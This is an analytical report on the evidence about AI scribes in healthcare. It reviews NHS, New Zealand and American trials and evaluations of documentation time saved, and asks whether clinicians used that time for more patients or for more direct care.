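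Officials have also given different accounts of how strong the evidence is. In March 2026, *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (Digital Health News, 2026) reported that an unpublished government plan called scribes a "no regrets" priority, on the grounds that the productivity case for them was proven. The plan set aside £200 million for the first year of a national rollout, though the Treasury had not yet approved it. By August, NHS England listed scribes among the more innovative services for which "the evidence base is weaker" (*Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology*, NHS England, 2026).

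The August estimate puts the benefits of the programme that includes scribes at £15.3 billion by March 2036, mostly in staff time. Officials reached that figure by multiplying each benefit promised in the business cases by a confidence percentage of between 2% and 30%, so the unadjusted total must have been at least £51 billion.

They also treat all the productivity savings as "non-cash releasing", so they are not yet counting on lower staff spending. They typically value clinicians' time by multiplying the hours saved by their hourly cost. An hour saved is then worth the same whether the doctor spends it with a patient, on training or at home. This is a reasonable way to value staff time, but the resulting figure is not evidence that patients will get more care of either kind.

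### New Zealand's emergency departments

New Zealand's government put more emphasis on throughput from the start. In the New Zealand National Party's *AI scribe to speed up emergency care for patients* (2025), health minister Simeon Brown announced that Health New Zealand, the public health service, had bought 1,000 scribe licences for emergency departments. His main evidence was that doctors in pilots at Hawke's Bay and Whanganui had seen an average of one more patient per shift, which would mean faster care and less waiting. He also said the tool would make the consultation "more personal".

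McBeth (2025), in *AI tool boosts ED productivity in Hawke's Bay*, reported that the evidence from Hawke's Bay came from ten clinicians over two months. The time spent on each patient's notes fell from around 17 minutes to just over four, according to eHealthNews.nz, which also links the AI scribe to a national target for emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours.

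A doctor who saves thirteen minutes on each of eight patients, York's figure for a shift, gains about 100 minutes. Seeing one extra patient might not take all of that time. RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025) reports that after-hours paperwork fell by 81% in the two pilots. Doctors may therefore have split the time between seeing another patient and finishing sooner, although ministers put the extra patient first.

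Some New Zealand clinicians wanted better evaluation before the country relied on these results, according to RNZ (2025). The rollout went ahead, and by late February 2026 every emergency department had access to the scribe. Brown again cited one extra patient per shift and said the scribe would help clinicians "spend more time with patients" (RNZ). Health New Zealand was also seeking approval for more than 1,000 further licences, mostly for mental health teams (eHealthNews.nz). Extra patients per shift would be a much less suitable measure of success for those teams, because listening is a large part of the treatment.

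Other public services describe similar savings differently. Metro South Health, in the Australian state of Queensland, presents the 59 minutes a day that its AI scribe saves doctors as time to focus on patients.

### Rules about extra patients

It is hard to find a published health-system rule that requires clinicians to see more patients in return for an AI scribe, or one that forbids managers from asking them to. Local contracts could contain either kind of rule. In England, it was unclear in July 2026 which parts of the technology programme trusts would have to adopt. Ciarán Devane, chief executive of the NHS Alliance, called for clarity on this in Healthcare Management's *AI triage and ambient voice technology among £10bn NHS innovations* (2026).

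Without a rule, local managers and doctors have to negotiate. Seth Howard of Epic told Healthcare Dive that American health systems and their doctors need to discuss whether the saved time should give doctors some flexibility during the day or go to more patients. Doctors have some bargaining power because they are expensive to replace. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that many health systems are softening their demands for a financial return on AI scribes as they realise what it costs to recruit and retain doctors. A system that buys scribes to keep its doctors happy would undermine that aim if it filled all the saved time with more patients.

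The pressure on English managers is stronger. The waiting list was 7.4 million in August 2026, after rising for the fourth time in five months. A manager who did not use saved time for appointments would have to justify that to people on the list as well as to NHS England.

### Proposals to protect the time

The Health Foundation's main proposal is to decide how to use the saved time before it is absorbed into the working day. It says employers should discuss this with staff while introducing a technology and, where appropriate, write the result into job plans, which set out how a clinician's working hours are divided. For instance, a hospital might agree that half the time an AI scribe saves will go to extra appointments and half to teaching. The teaching would then be in the timetable, and a manager would have to reopen the agreement to remove it.

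Several clinicians the Health Foundation interviewed wanted a bargain of this kind. Faith Ndebele, a consultant psychiatrist, suggested that staff could agree on ways to increase capacity if the system gave something back, such as time for wellbeing or professional development. Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist at Great Ormond Street, thought staff would accept changes more readily if they got "protected" time for other activities. Barney Kennedy, a physiotherapist, wanted patients to share in the decision too. Without patients involved, managers and doctors could easily agree on a split that suits them both but gives patients neither longer appointments nor shorter waits.

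The Health Foundation argues that protected time can also raise productivity. Training improves skills, quality improvement can remove wasted steps, and clinicians are less likely to leave if their jobs are bearable. These gains are plausible, but they arrive slowly and are hard to trace to the protected time. A trust that has to show 2% growth this year can count an extra clinic much sooner.

Eight professional bodies, including several royal colleges, helped with the research, but their senior members did not all want the same thing. Toni Brunning, a council member of the Royal College of Anaesthetists, thought that smoother processes would let teams do more operations in a day and that staff would find this satisfying. Stephen Harden of the Royal College of Radiologists also wanted more throughput. Physiotherapists and psychiatrists talked more about better conversations and prevention.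 These were personal views rather than college policy. The split makes sense because a longer appointment may help a psychiatrist's patient much more than a longer slot on an operating list would help an anaesthetist's patient.

The British Medical Association recommends 15-minute GP appointments, which are another possible use for the saved time. The recommendation is not a policy on AI, but a practice that now books ten-minute appointments could use an AI scribe to make up part of the extra five minutes. If the scribe saved only two or three minutes, the practice would still have to offer fewer appointments or find more staff.

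National policy has taken up some of the Health Foundation's advice. According to Jon Hoeksma of the research firm Future Health Intelligence, the unpublished plan of March 2026 would put half of the investment into changing how staff work instead of buying more technology. The planning framework also includes job planning, but as part of a drive to raise outpatient productivity. In it, NHS England tells trusts to standardise their clinic templates in line with national guides on good practice and job planning. None of the national commitments described here reserves any of the saved time for longer consultations, training or rest, so a trust that wants to protect that time must do so itself while still meeting the 2% target.

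## What randomised trials show about time saved and its use

York's estimate for A&E came from a before-and-after comparison of 24 clinicians. A randomised trial gives a more reliable figure for the time saved, because chance decides who gets the AI scribe. Otherwise, the doctors who adopt one may be the keenest, or the furthest behind with their notes.

The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two products at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). A team at the University of Wisconsin tested a third product, and two of its members describe the results in the slides *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). Researchers at Duke University followed in May 2026 with *Comparing ambient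 scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Who took part | Documentation time | After-hours record work | Burnout | Visits or direct patient time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 doctors, with one of two scribes or none, for two months | 9.5% less per note with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Not a listed outcome | Slightly better scores with either scribe | Not a listed outcome |
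| Wisconsin | 66 clinicians, starting at staggered dates over 24 weeks | About 22 minutes less per eight-hour day | About 11 minutes less per day, not statistically significant | Down 0.44 points on a five-point scale | Not a listed outcome |
| Duke | 160 clinicians, using two scribes in turn for about a month each | 3.2 minutes less per day with one scribe than with the other | No meaningful difference | Better with both scribes than before | Not among the main results |

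The last column is the one that matters most for the dispute between Topol and his critics, and it is empty.

### Twenty-three seconds a note at UCLA

The UCLA researchers recruited 313 outpatient doctors through department-wide emails and nominations from leaders, according to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. The 238 who qualified came from 14 specialties. From November 2024 to early January 2025, a third of them had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a rival product, Nabla, and a third wrote their notes as usual.

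Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts these savings at 23 seconds and 5 seconds per note. Over a session of fifteen patients, saving 23 seconds a note frees less than six minutes, too little for a manager to fit in another patient.

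The average saving is low partly because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, and the researchers averaged over all notes, including those the doctors typed themselves. If the whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used Nabla, it was about 78 seconds for each of those visits. A doctor who used Nabla in every visit would save nearly twenty minutes a session at that rate. That estimate is probably too high, since doctors are likely to use a scribe in the visits where they expect it to help.

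The figures also leave out some of the time doctors spent checking notes. Lukac and colleagues divided the minutes each doctor spent writing notes in the patient record by the number of notes, so they did not count time spent correcting a draft in the scribe's own app before it reached the record. If Nabla users spent an average of 23 seconds per note on these corrections, they saved no time. In *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods*, Olsson, Czajkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for randomised trials that measured documentation time up to the final signature. They found four American trials, including UCLA's, none of which counted the editing time.

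The burnout results do not match the time savings. DAX users saved almost no time, but their task load score fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 31.7 for Nabla users. Work exhaustion also fell slightly more with DAX. One explanation is that a scribe makes a visit less tiring even when it does not make the note faster, because the doctor no longer has to listen and type at once. Another is that doctors reported less strain because they knew they had been given a tool meant to help them. Olsson and colleagues warn about this placebo effect, and the trial cannot rule it out. If the first explanation is right, a scribe can benefit doctors without freeing any time for managers to reallocate.

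Lukac and colleagues did not list the number of patients seen or the time spent with them among the trial's outcomes. Researchers have registered a follow-up analysis with ISRCTN, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, which will pool the two scribe groups and compare patients' ratings of how well their doctors communicated. Higher ratings would suggest that patients got more attention, but not that they got more time.

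### Twenty-two minutes a day at Wisconsin

The Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the software, but in random order. The team split 66 clinicians, 48 of them doctors, into three groups that started using the scribe, Abridge, on different dates, and compared those who had started with those still waiting. They used it for a median of 71% of notes, much more than clinicians at UCLA did.

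*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that summarises the published results, gives a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation per eight-hour working day. Scaling the data to an eight-hour day produced some implausibly high values, but when Afshar and Baumann excluded them, time in notes still fell by 0.34 hours. After-hours record work fell by 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes), with a confidence interval from 0.38 hours to zero. A real reduction in after-hours work is therefore quite possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

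Burnout, one of the trial's two main outcomes, improved by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The proportion of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, too little to meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

Twenty-two minutes is enough for one more appointment a day, or for about two extra minutes with each of ten patients. The team did not measure whether either happened. In interviews afterwards, ten of the clinicians described focusing more on the patient and rarely working outside hours. Twenty patients, out of 856 invited, also gave interviews and described clinicians as more present and attentive. Both groups were small and chose to take part, and the ten clinicians used the scribe in most of their visits. I expect clinicians who disliked it would say something different.

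The hospital's use of the savings is better documented, though it saved money more than time. UW Health, the university's health system, had been paying for remote human scribes. After it expanded the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number using a human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. Afshar and Baumann's slides also list a $2 million budget reduction funded from these savings. Clinicians who switched from a human scribe to the AI scribe may have gained no time, because someone else was already writing most of their notes.

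Something similar could happen in Sweden, where doctors mostly dictate their notes and medical secretaries type them. Olsson and colleagues write that the main economic reason for buying AI scribes is to rely less on those secretaries. A doctor who used to dictate for a minute and now has to correct a long draft could lose time. The health service would still save money if it employed fewer secretaries, but doctors would have no extra time for more patients or longer conversations.

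### The Duke trial and the smaller ones

Chowdhury and colleagues gave all 160 of their clinicians a scribe, so their trial compares products better than it measures the time a scribe saves. Half the clinicians started with one product and half with the other, then they switched. Dr. Jayne (2026), in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, describes phases of about a month, with ten days in between for training on the second product. The clinicians were the first 160 volunteers to return the opening survey.

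Clinicians preferred the product that saved them more time, though it saved only 3.2 minutes a day more than the other. Burnout scores improved with both. After-hours record work barely changed, which Chowdhury and colleagues attributed to who volunteered and to the timing of the study, which included holidays. Neither this trial nor Wisconsin's provides strong evidence that scribes will let doctors stop working in the evening.

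The other three trials in Olsson and colleagues' review had between 23 and 45 participants. In the largest, by Kakaday and colleagues, 12 of the 25 clinicians given a scribe used it in fewer than 45% of eligible visits. The researchers also compared each group with its own past instead of with the other group, which loses the benefit of random assignment. Shin and colleagues, who studied 23 paediatricians, did include a measure of output, RVUs per visit, but this could rise without any extra patients being seen. Olsson and colleagues judged the randomisation in this trial too flawed to trust its findings.

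The pooled evidence on time saved is also unclear. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty that scribes save documentation time as low, and its interval for the effect runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. A planned Canadian trial of 64 doctors would add something new by including the quality of the interaction between doctor and patient among its main outcomes.

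### Human scribes and patients seen per hour

Saved time is more likely to turn into throughput in emergency departments, where the next patient is usually waiting. Walker and colleagues (2019) tested this with human scribes in *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput*, a BMJ trial in five Australian emergency departments. They randomly assigned trained scribes to some of the doctors' shifts and counted the patients.

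With a scribe, doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour instead of 1.13, an increase of 16%, or about three extra patients over two eight-hour shifts. The increase did not require a change to booking templates. The median patient also spent 19 minutes less in the department. Walker and colleagues did not measure how long doctors spent at the bedside, so the extra patients could have come entirely from less paperwork, or partly from shorter conversations.

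The New Zealand pilots, which were not randomised, reported a similar gain of about one patient per shift with AI scribes. Mass General Research Institute's much larger comparison found no gain in hourly productivity from either AI or human scribes. The Australian result therefore shows that an emergency department can use saved time to see more patients, but not that this usually happens.

AI scribes will probably help less than human ones. The human scribes in Australia also arranged tests, tracked down information and booked beds, while an AI scribe that only drafts notes leaves those tasks to the doctor. AI scribes may also be less helpful with the notes themselves. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

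Doctors in emergency departments also use AI scribes selectively. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, followed a staged rollout at Stanford over 13 months. Doctors used the scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible encounters, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of those 976. On-shift documentation took 2 minutes 45 seconds with the scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without. But doctors tended to choose it for less urgent patients, whose notes may be quicker to write anyway. Saving about a minute in one encounter in nine would not noticeably change a department's queue.

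### Mammograms and the hours radiologists got back

The largest saving in any of these trials was in breast screening. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the comparison group in the MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, was screened this way. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

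In interim results from about 80,000 of the women, screening with AI cut the number of readings by 44%. That was roughly 37,000 fewer readings, which would free about 740 hours of a radiologist's time at fifty readings an hour. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

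This is much stronger evidence of a saving than any AI scribe trial offers, but MASAI did not track what the radiologists did with the hours saved. Its design would have made that difficult, because the researchers randomised the women, not the radiologists. The same radiologists could read scans from both groups, so there was no separate control group of radiologists whose use of time could serve as a comparison.

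A screening programme decides how many women to invite, so faster reading does not automatically mean more mammograms. The time saved would more likely go to something other than reading mammograms. Radiologists could spend it on biopsies and on talking to women the programme has called back, which would be valuable direct patient time. They could also read CT scans for another department, or the hospital could leave a vacancy unfilled. Finding more cancers also creates some work. To know which of these happened, someone would have to compare radiologists' timetables before and after a hospital adopted the system.

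### Why random assignment says little about use

Like Tan and Heng's study, these trials were probably too short to show whether managers would change the schedule. The UCLA trial lasted two months, and Lukac and colleagues set aside the first month for doctors to learn the software. UCLA Health acknowledges that the trial was short and took place at a single centre, and calls for longer studies at several institutions that also measure the cost and quality of care.

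Trials that randomise individual doctors also miss changes that managers make for all doctors, and running the trials for longer would not fix this. Suppose a manager sees that scribes save time and shortens every appointment in the clinic from fifteen minutes to thirteen. Doctors with and without scribes would then see the same number of extra patients, so the trial would find no difference in throughput between them, even though the critics' prediction had come true.

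The stepped-wedge design has a related weakness. Once the last group has started, there is no group left to compare with, and that is about when managers would have enough experience to change the schedule. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which describes the methods of the Wisconsin trial, explains that the hospital had bought its licences for clinical use regardless of the trial and could not practically start everyone at once. Staggering the start was therefore a sensible way to learn something from the rollout.

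Trials that measure only the person using the scribe can also miss work that moves to someone else. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, argues that AI tends to displace work more than remove it, turning writing into checking and possibly passing tasks from doctors to nurses and assistants. Few studies have examined whether tasks pass to other staff, so the evidence for that is thin. Sucharitrak proposes trials that measure the whole team's workload, and observers who record where the checking is done and how long it takes.

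Randomising whole clinics or hospitals would solve the problem of the shared schedule, because managers could respond to the scribes in one place without affecting the comparison group. The US Congress required a trial of roughly this kind for human scribes. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* (Palani, Saeed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Veterans Health Administration randomly chose 12 medical centres to receive scribes, in emergency departments or in specialist clinics with long waits. The pilot ran for two years from June 2020, and its evaluators set out to measure productivity, waiting times and patient satisfaction in cardiology and orthopaedics.

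A similar trial of AI scribes would also need to measure how many minutes clinicians spend with each patient and when they stop work. Studies of clinic records, such as a five-centre American cohort, can follow doctors for longer and count their visits, but they lack random assignment.

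## What the nine-site NHS evaluation found

The randomised trials measured neither the number of patients seen nor the time spent with them. England's largest evaluation of an AI scribe measured both, though without random assignment. Between May 2024 and April 2025, Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, tested the technology for NHS England in hospital clinics, a general practice, a mental health service, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. Observers measured time with patients in the clinics, and the emergency department counted the patients it saw.

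### How the evaluation worked

Clinicians first worked as usual and then with the scribe, so most of the results compare the same people before and after. The observed part covered 2,095 appointments with 104 clinicians at five sites. Each clinician saw at least nine patients with the scribe and nine without. An observer in the room used a timing app to record what the clinician was doing. Time counted as direct care only when the clinician was speaking to or examining the patient and not also doing another task, such as typing, reading the record, ordering tests or writing by hand.

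Announcements usually cite nine sites and more than 17,000 patient encounters. The nine sites are eight organisations, because Crosslands Surgery, a general practice in west London, appears twice, once with observers and once without. Observers attended only 1,068 of the 17,452 encounters with the scribe. Another 7,727 came from everyday use at Crosslands.

TORTUS, a British start-up, made the only scribe in the evaluation. Great Ormond Street Hospital had worked with the company since 2023, and the evaluation's protocol gave both of them roles. TORTUS kept improving the software during the year as clinicians reported problems, although each site used a fixed version while it took part. The hospital's own team did the timing, and it included Shankar Sridharan, who was both the hospital's chief clinical information officer and NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. The hospital and TORTUS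 were partners in developing and testing a product, and both had reasons to hope it would work, though this does not make the timings wrong.

### A larger share of a shorter appointment

The best-known result, a 23.5% rise in direct patient time, refers to the share of the appointment spent on direct care. The median share rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, while the median appointment length fell by 8.2%, from 18.4 minutes to 16.9. Because appointments were shorter, the minutes of direct care rose by only about 13% (1.235 × 0.918 = 1.134).

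The table applies the same percentages to a 30-minute appointment.

| Minutes | Median appointment, before | Median appointment, with scribe | 30-minute appointment, before | 30-minute appointment, with scribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | 12.9 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 23.8 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Total | 18.4 | 16.9 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

In the 30-minute appointment, the scribe removes 5.3 minutes of other work. The patient gets 2.8 of those minutes and the appointment ends 2.5 minutes early, so slightly more than half the saved time goes to the patient. If direct minutes had risen by 23.5%, the patient would have gained 4.9 minutes. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, but the average changes per clinician (a 14.1-percentage-point rise in the direct share and a 5.9% fall in appointment length) also imply that direct minutes rose by about 13%.

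Published accounts dropped the distinction almost immediately. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* and Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Implementing AI-Scribing into outpatient clinics to enhance care and reduce burnout* (2025) both describe a 23.5% increase in "direct patient interaction time". TORTUS's *More time with the patient. Less time with the keyboard* labels the figure "Direct care time" and prints the two percentages beneath it. NHS England's later promise of up to a quarter more time with patients probably comes from the same figure.

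Even the 13% may reflect a gain in attention more than in conversation. The observers didn't count listening while typing as direct care, so a doctor who stopped typing because of the scribe could score higher even if the patient talked for slightly less time in total. Most patients would probably prefer a doctor who isn't typing. Some of the new talk was also meant for the software. One clinician described "saying out loud" each step of a physical examination so that the scribe would pick it up, and an observer would probably have counted that as direct care.

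The timings exclude work done after the patient left, so some of the 8.2% reduction could come from clinicians correcting the draft later. Their survey answers suggest that this was not the main reason. With the scribe, they reported finishing more of their notes by the end of the session and being more satisfied with the time it took to review and edit them.

Surveys of 251 patients seen without the scribe and 186 seen with it showed no significant change in satisfaction, and neither did surveys of parents and carers. Ratings were already very high, which left little room for improvement, and only about a third of those taking part responded. But among the 122 clinicians who completed surveys both before and after, agreement that they had enough time with each patient rose significantly, as did agreement that they could give their full attention.

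The evidence for more direct care is firmer than the evidence for shorter appointments, because an earlier pilot at the same hospital found only the former. In that pilot, 11 clinicians raised the share of appointment time they spent on direct care from 71% to 80%, while appointments stayed at 20 minutes on average. That gave each patient 1.8 more minutes of direct care, close to the 1.7 minutes in the larger evaluation.

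### St George's emergency department

St George's had the only emergency department in the evaluation, and York used its results for the national estimate. Of the department's 90 staff, 24 clinicians used the scribe, in 4,664 encounters. The average number of patients per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36. Great Ormond Street Hospital reports this as a 13.4% increase, but the two averages give 13.8%. Clinicians took about seven minutes less to write the first note, and the time from a clinician taking on a case to the patient being ready to leave or be admitted fell by 7.45%.

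Nobody timed conversations at St George's, so the extra patients could have come from faster notes or from less time with each person. On a rough calculation, faster notes are the likelier explanation. If a shift lasts eight hours, a clinician who sees 9.10 patients spends about 53 minutes on each, and one who sees 10.36 spends about 46. The difference of six to seven minutes is almost exactly the time saved on notes, which would leave the rest of each patient's care as long as before. If shifts lasted ten hours, the difference would be eight minutes, and about a minute of that would have to come from something other than notes.

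The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Arrivals, staffing and the severity of cases in an emergency department change from month to month, and any of these could alter how many patients a clinician sees. The 66 staff who did not use the scribe could have served as a comparison group. If they had also seen 13% more patients, the scribe would not explain the increase.

The health minister Stephen Kinnock nevertheless praised technology that lets clinicians "spend more time with patients" when he visited the department in September 2025, according to St George's. The same account equates the 47 minutes saved per shift with seeing one more patient, which would increase the total time clinicians spend with patients but not the time each patient gets.

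Emergency patients at St George's may also have received more attention, but nobody surveyed them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examined patient surveys from 14 American emergency departments. When the clinician had used a scribe, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for taking the time to listen, compared with 76.6% otherwise. Clinicians used the scribe for only 8.6% of notes and decided when to use it, so they may have chosen calmer conversations. The study found no difference in the time clinicians spent editing notes, but it measured that time only after a first draft existed, which excluded the stage when a scribe should save the most time.

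### General practice, mental health and ambulances

The other settings contributed many encounters but few measurements of how anyone used the time.

| Setting | Clinicians using the scribe | Encounters with it | Patients seen | Direct patient time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five observed sites | 104 | 1,068 | No figure | Up about 13% per appointment |
| General practice, everyday use | 10 | 7,727 | No figure | No figure |
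| Perinatal mental health | 7 | 172 | No figure | No figure |
| Emergency department | 24 | 4,664 | Up 13.4% per shift | No figure |
| Ambulance telephone hub | 11 | 656 | 15% more per hour than colleagues | No figure |
| Ambulance crews | 7 | 344 | Down 0.7% per shift | No figure |

At Crosslands, observers timed ten clinicians in 100 appointments without the scribe and 103 with it. The headline results combine these appointments with those at the hospital clinics. The practice later used the scribe in 7,727 encounters, but this figure does not show whether it saw more patients. One clinician, who used to write notes after the clinic or at the end of the day, said that the scribe "massively shortened my day". The time this clinician saved did not go to longer or extra appointments.

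The mental health service, which treats women during pregnancy and after birth, produced too little data for firm conclusions. One clinician stopped taking notes after a couple of sessions and could give the patient full attention. Another said the tool reduced patients' often traumatic stories to two-sentence summaries. A third worried about having to see "patient after patient after patient", and pointed out that typing up a session is partly how a clinician thinks it through.

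The ambulance service tried the scribe in two kinds of work, one of them in its telephone hub, where clinicians assess callers who may not need an ambulance. During April 2025, hub clinicians with the scribe took 15 minutes per assessment and handled 2.3 patients an hour, while their colleagues took 17 minutes and handled 2.0. Multiplying these figures gives about 34 minutes of assessment per hour for both groups, so the scribe users seem to have used all the time they saved to take more calls. But the users were volunteers, and the comparison doesn't include their own earlier figures, so they may have been quicker than their colleagues before they had the scribe.

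The result was different for ambulance crews, who spent 41 minutes with patients before taking them to hospital, down from 44, but needed a minute longer after handing them over. Overall, they saved 2.8 minutes on a job of nearly an hour and saw no more patients per shift. Five clinicians in fast-response cars went from 4.25 patients a shift to 4.5, but Great Ormond Street Hospital itself warns that this result is too small to rely on. The report counts the shorter time at the scene as an efficiency gain, though frightened patients might not see it as one.

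### Why the clinics and the emergency department differed

Clinicians in the booked clinics gave patients more attention, while the emergency department saw more patients. The most obvious reason is queues, since an emergency clinician usually has another patient waiting and a clinician in a booked clinic can keep talking to the current one. The ambulance results fit this explanation, because the service saw more patients where callers were waiting on the line, but not where crews also depended on dispatchers, traffic and hospital handovers.

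The contrast is less clear than it looks, however, because no setting reported both direct care and throughput. The evaluation focused on direct care in the clinics, while St George's chose patients per shift as its first performance indicator and listed "improved productivity" as the aim. Each reported a gain in the outcome it had chosen to measure. The clinics might also have been able to fit in more patients, and the emergency patients might have had better conversations, but the results would not have shown either.

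The clinicians were volunteers. Comparing them with their own earlier work removes the risk that the enthusiastic ones were already faster, but they may still have tried harder with a tool they wanted to keep. Sixteen of the 120 clinicians who started at the observed sites are missing from the main analysis, nine of them from one site. If they left because the scribe slowed them down, the averages overstate its benefit. Not all the volunteers liked the scribe, though, and at one of the first sites 86% rated it low enough to count as unwilling to recommend it.

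Being watched is a weaker explanation, since an observer sat in the room both with and without the scribe. But everyone knew when the scribe was on, and clinicians whose hands are free may look at the patient more than usual when they are being watched. This could account for some of the increase in direct care, but probably not most of it. The average clinician's share rose by 14 percentage points (confidence interval 11 to 17), and a tool that replaces typing would be expected to reduce typing time. St George's had no observers, but staff there may have known that the department was logging their patients.

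### Whether the clinics booked more patients

Great Ormond Street Hospital does not report an increase in bookings after appointments got shorter, but it also does not report the number of patients per clinic, which could show whether there was one. Each appointment was 1.5 minutes shorter, so a clinic would need to see eleven or twelve patients to save enough time for one more.

Interviews with 55 clinicians suggest several other uses for the time. One caught up on email between patients. Another finished clinic letters in a few days instead of about three weeks, which could let a GP change a prescription sooner. Some saved no time, including one who took longer because they kept filling in the old template alongside the AI summary. An emergency clinician doubted they had saved any time but thought that "the NHS Trust is getting more doctor time out of me".

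The wider rollout has not yet shown whether the time saved goes to patient care or to higher throughput. Great Ormond Street Hospital made the scribe available across its outpatient clinics in October 2025. It promised more face-to-face time and less administration, but announced no target for bookings and has published no results on them. Barts Health, an east London hospital group, is extending the technology to outpatients and emergency departments and says that clinicians "could see more patients". About 250 of its staff joined a separate national trial. *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time* (Peek, Woodward and colleagues, 2026) warns that much of the evidence behind this fast adoption comes from weak study designs.

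A better test is under way. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes the next phase of the independent national evaluation, which covers hospital clinics, emergency departments and mental health services in four NHS trusts. The researchers plan to collect data from August 2026 to January 2027 and publish in February 2027. Where records allow, they will compare appointments with and without the scribe in the same service, and look at consultation length, patients per day or shift, and after-hours record work. They will also interview up to 36 staff about how they used any time saved.

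The study should be able to show whether clinics became busier, which the nine-site evaluation could not. But it includes no patients or observers, so it will reveal little about attention to patients. For the economic analysis, Morris and colleagues will test values from zero to 100% for the share of saved time that becomes extra consultations, whereas York fixed it at 80%. They will base their central estimate on what staff say in the interviews.

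## What American clinic records show after AI scribes arrive

The NHS evaluation had no comparison group, so St George's might have seen more patients anyway. American hospital systems can supply a comparison group because their electronic records log every visit and the time each clinician spends in the record, both for clinicians with an AI scribe and for colleagues without one. But the logs stop when the clinician closes the record, so they can't show whether each patient got more of the clinician's time.

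### Sixteen minutes of notes and half a visit

The largest of these studies, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* pooled records from 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five academic centres: Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, UC San Francisco (UCSF) and UC Davis. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of the clinicians gained access to a scribe. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with colleagues without access.

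For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, or 10%. Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, or only 3%, because these clinicians had been spending more than seven hours in the record for every eight scheduled with patients. After-hours record work fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. The drop was statistically significant when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham or Davis, so a small reduction is possible.

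Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected from the comparison with non-adopters, or about one extra patient every two weeks. In the unadjusted averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters. Scribe use therefore seems to be associated with a smaller decline in visits rather than busier clinics.

None of the five centres required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. The half visit is therefore the result when managers let clinicians decide, but Sparrow and Hatherley's prediction is about what managers will do. The most reliable estimates also cover only the first five months after adoption, which is early for managers to redesign schedules.

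"Adopter" here means anyone with access to a scribe, including people who rarely used it. Only 577 of the 1,809 adopters were known to use it for at least half their notes. The table shows how the results varied. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Adopters | Documentation, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Total record time, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Visits per week |
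|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,809 | −16.0 | −13.4 | +0.49 |
| Primary care | 509 | −26.9 | −25.0 | +0.18* |
| Medical specialties | 1,080 | −12.5 | −9.9 | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | 220 | −7.0 | −2.8* | +0.37* |
| Attending (fully trained) physicians | 1,574 | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.24* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 198 | −27.6 | −39.3 | +1.94 |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 37 | −94.4 | −113.9 | +2.56 |
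| Used scribe for at least half of notes | 577 | −27.3 | −21.3 | +1.02 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | −9.8 | −9.1 | +0.20* |

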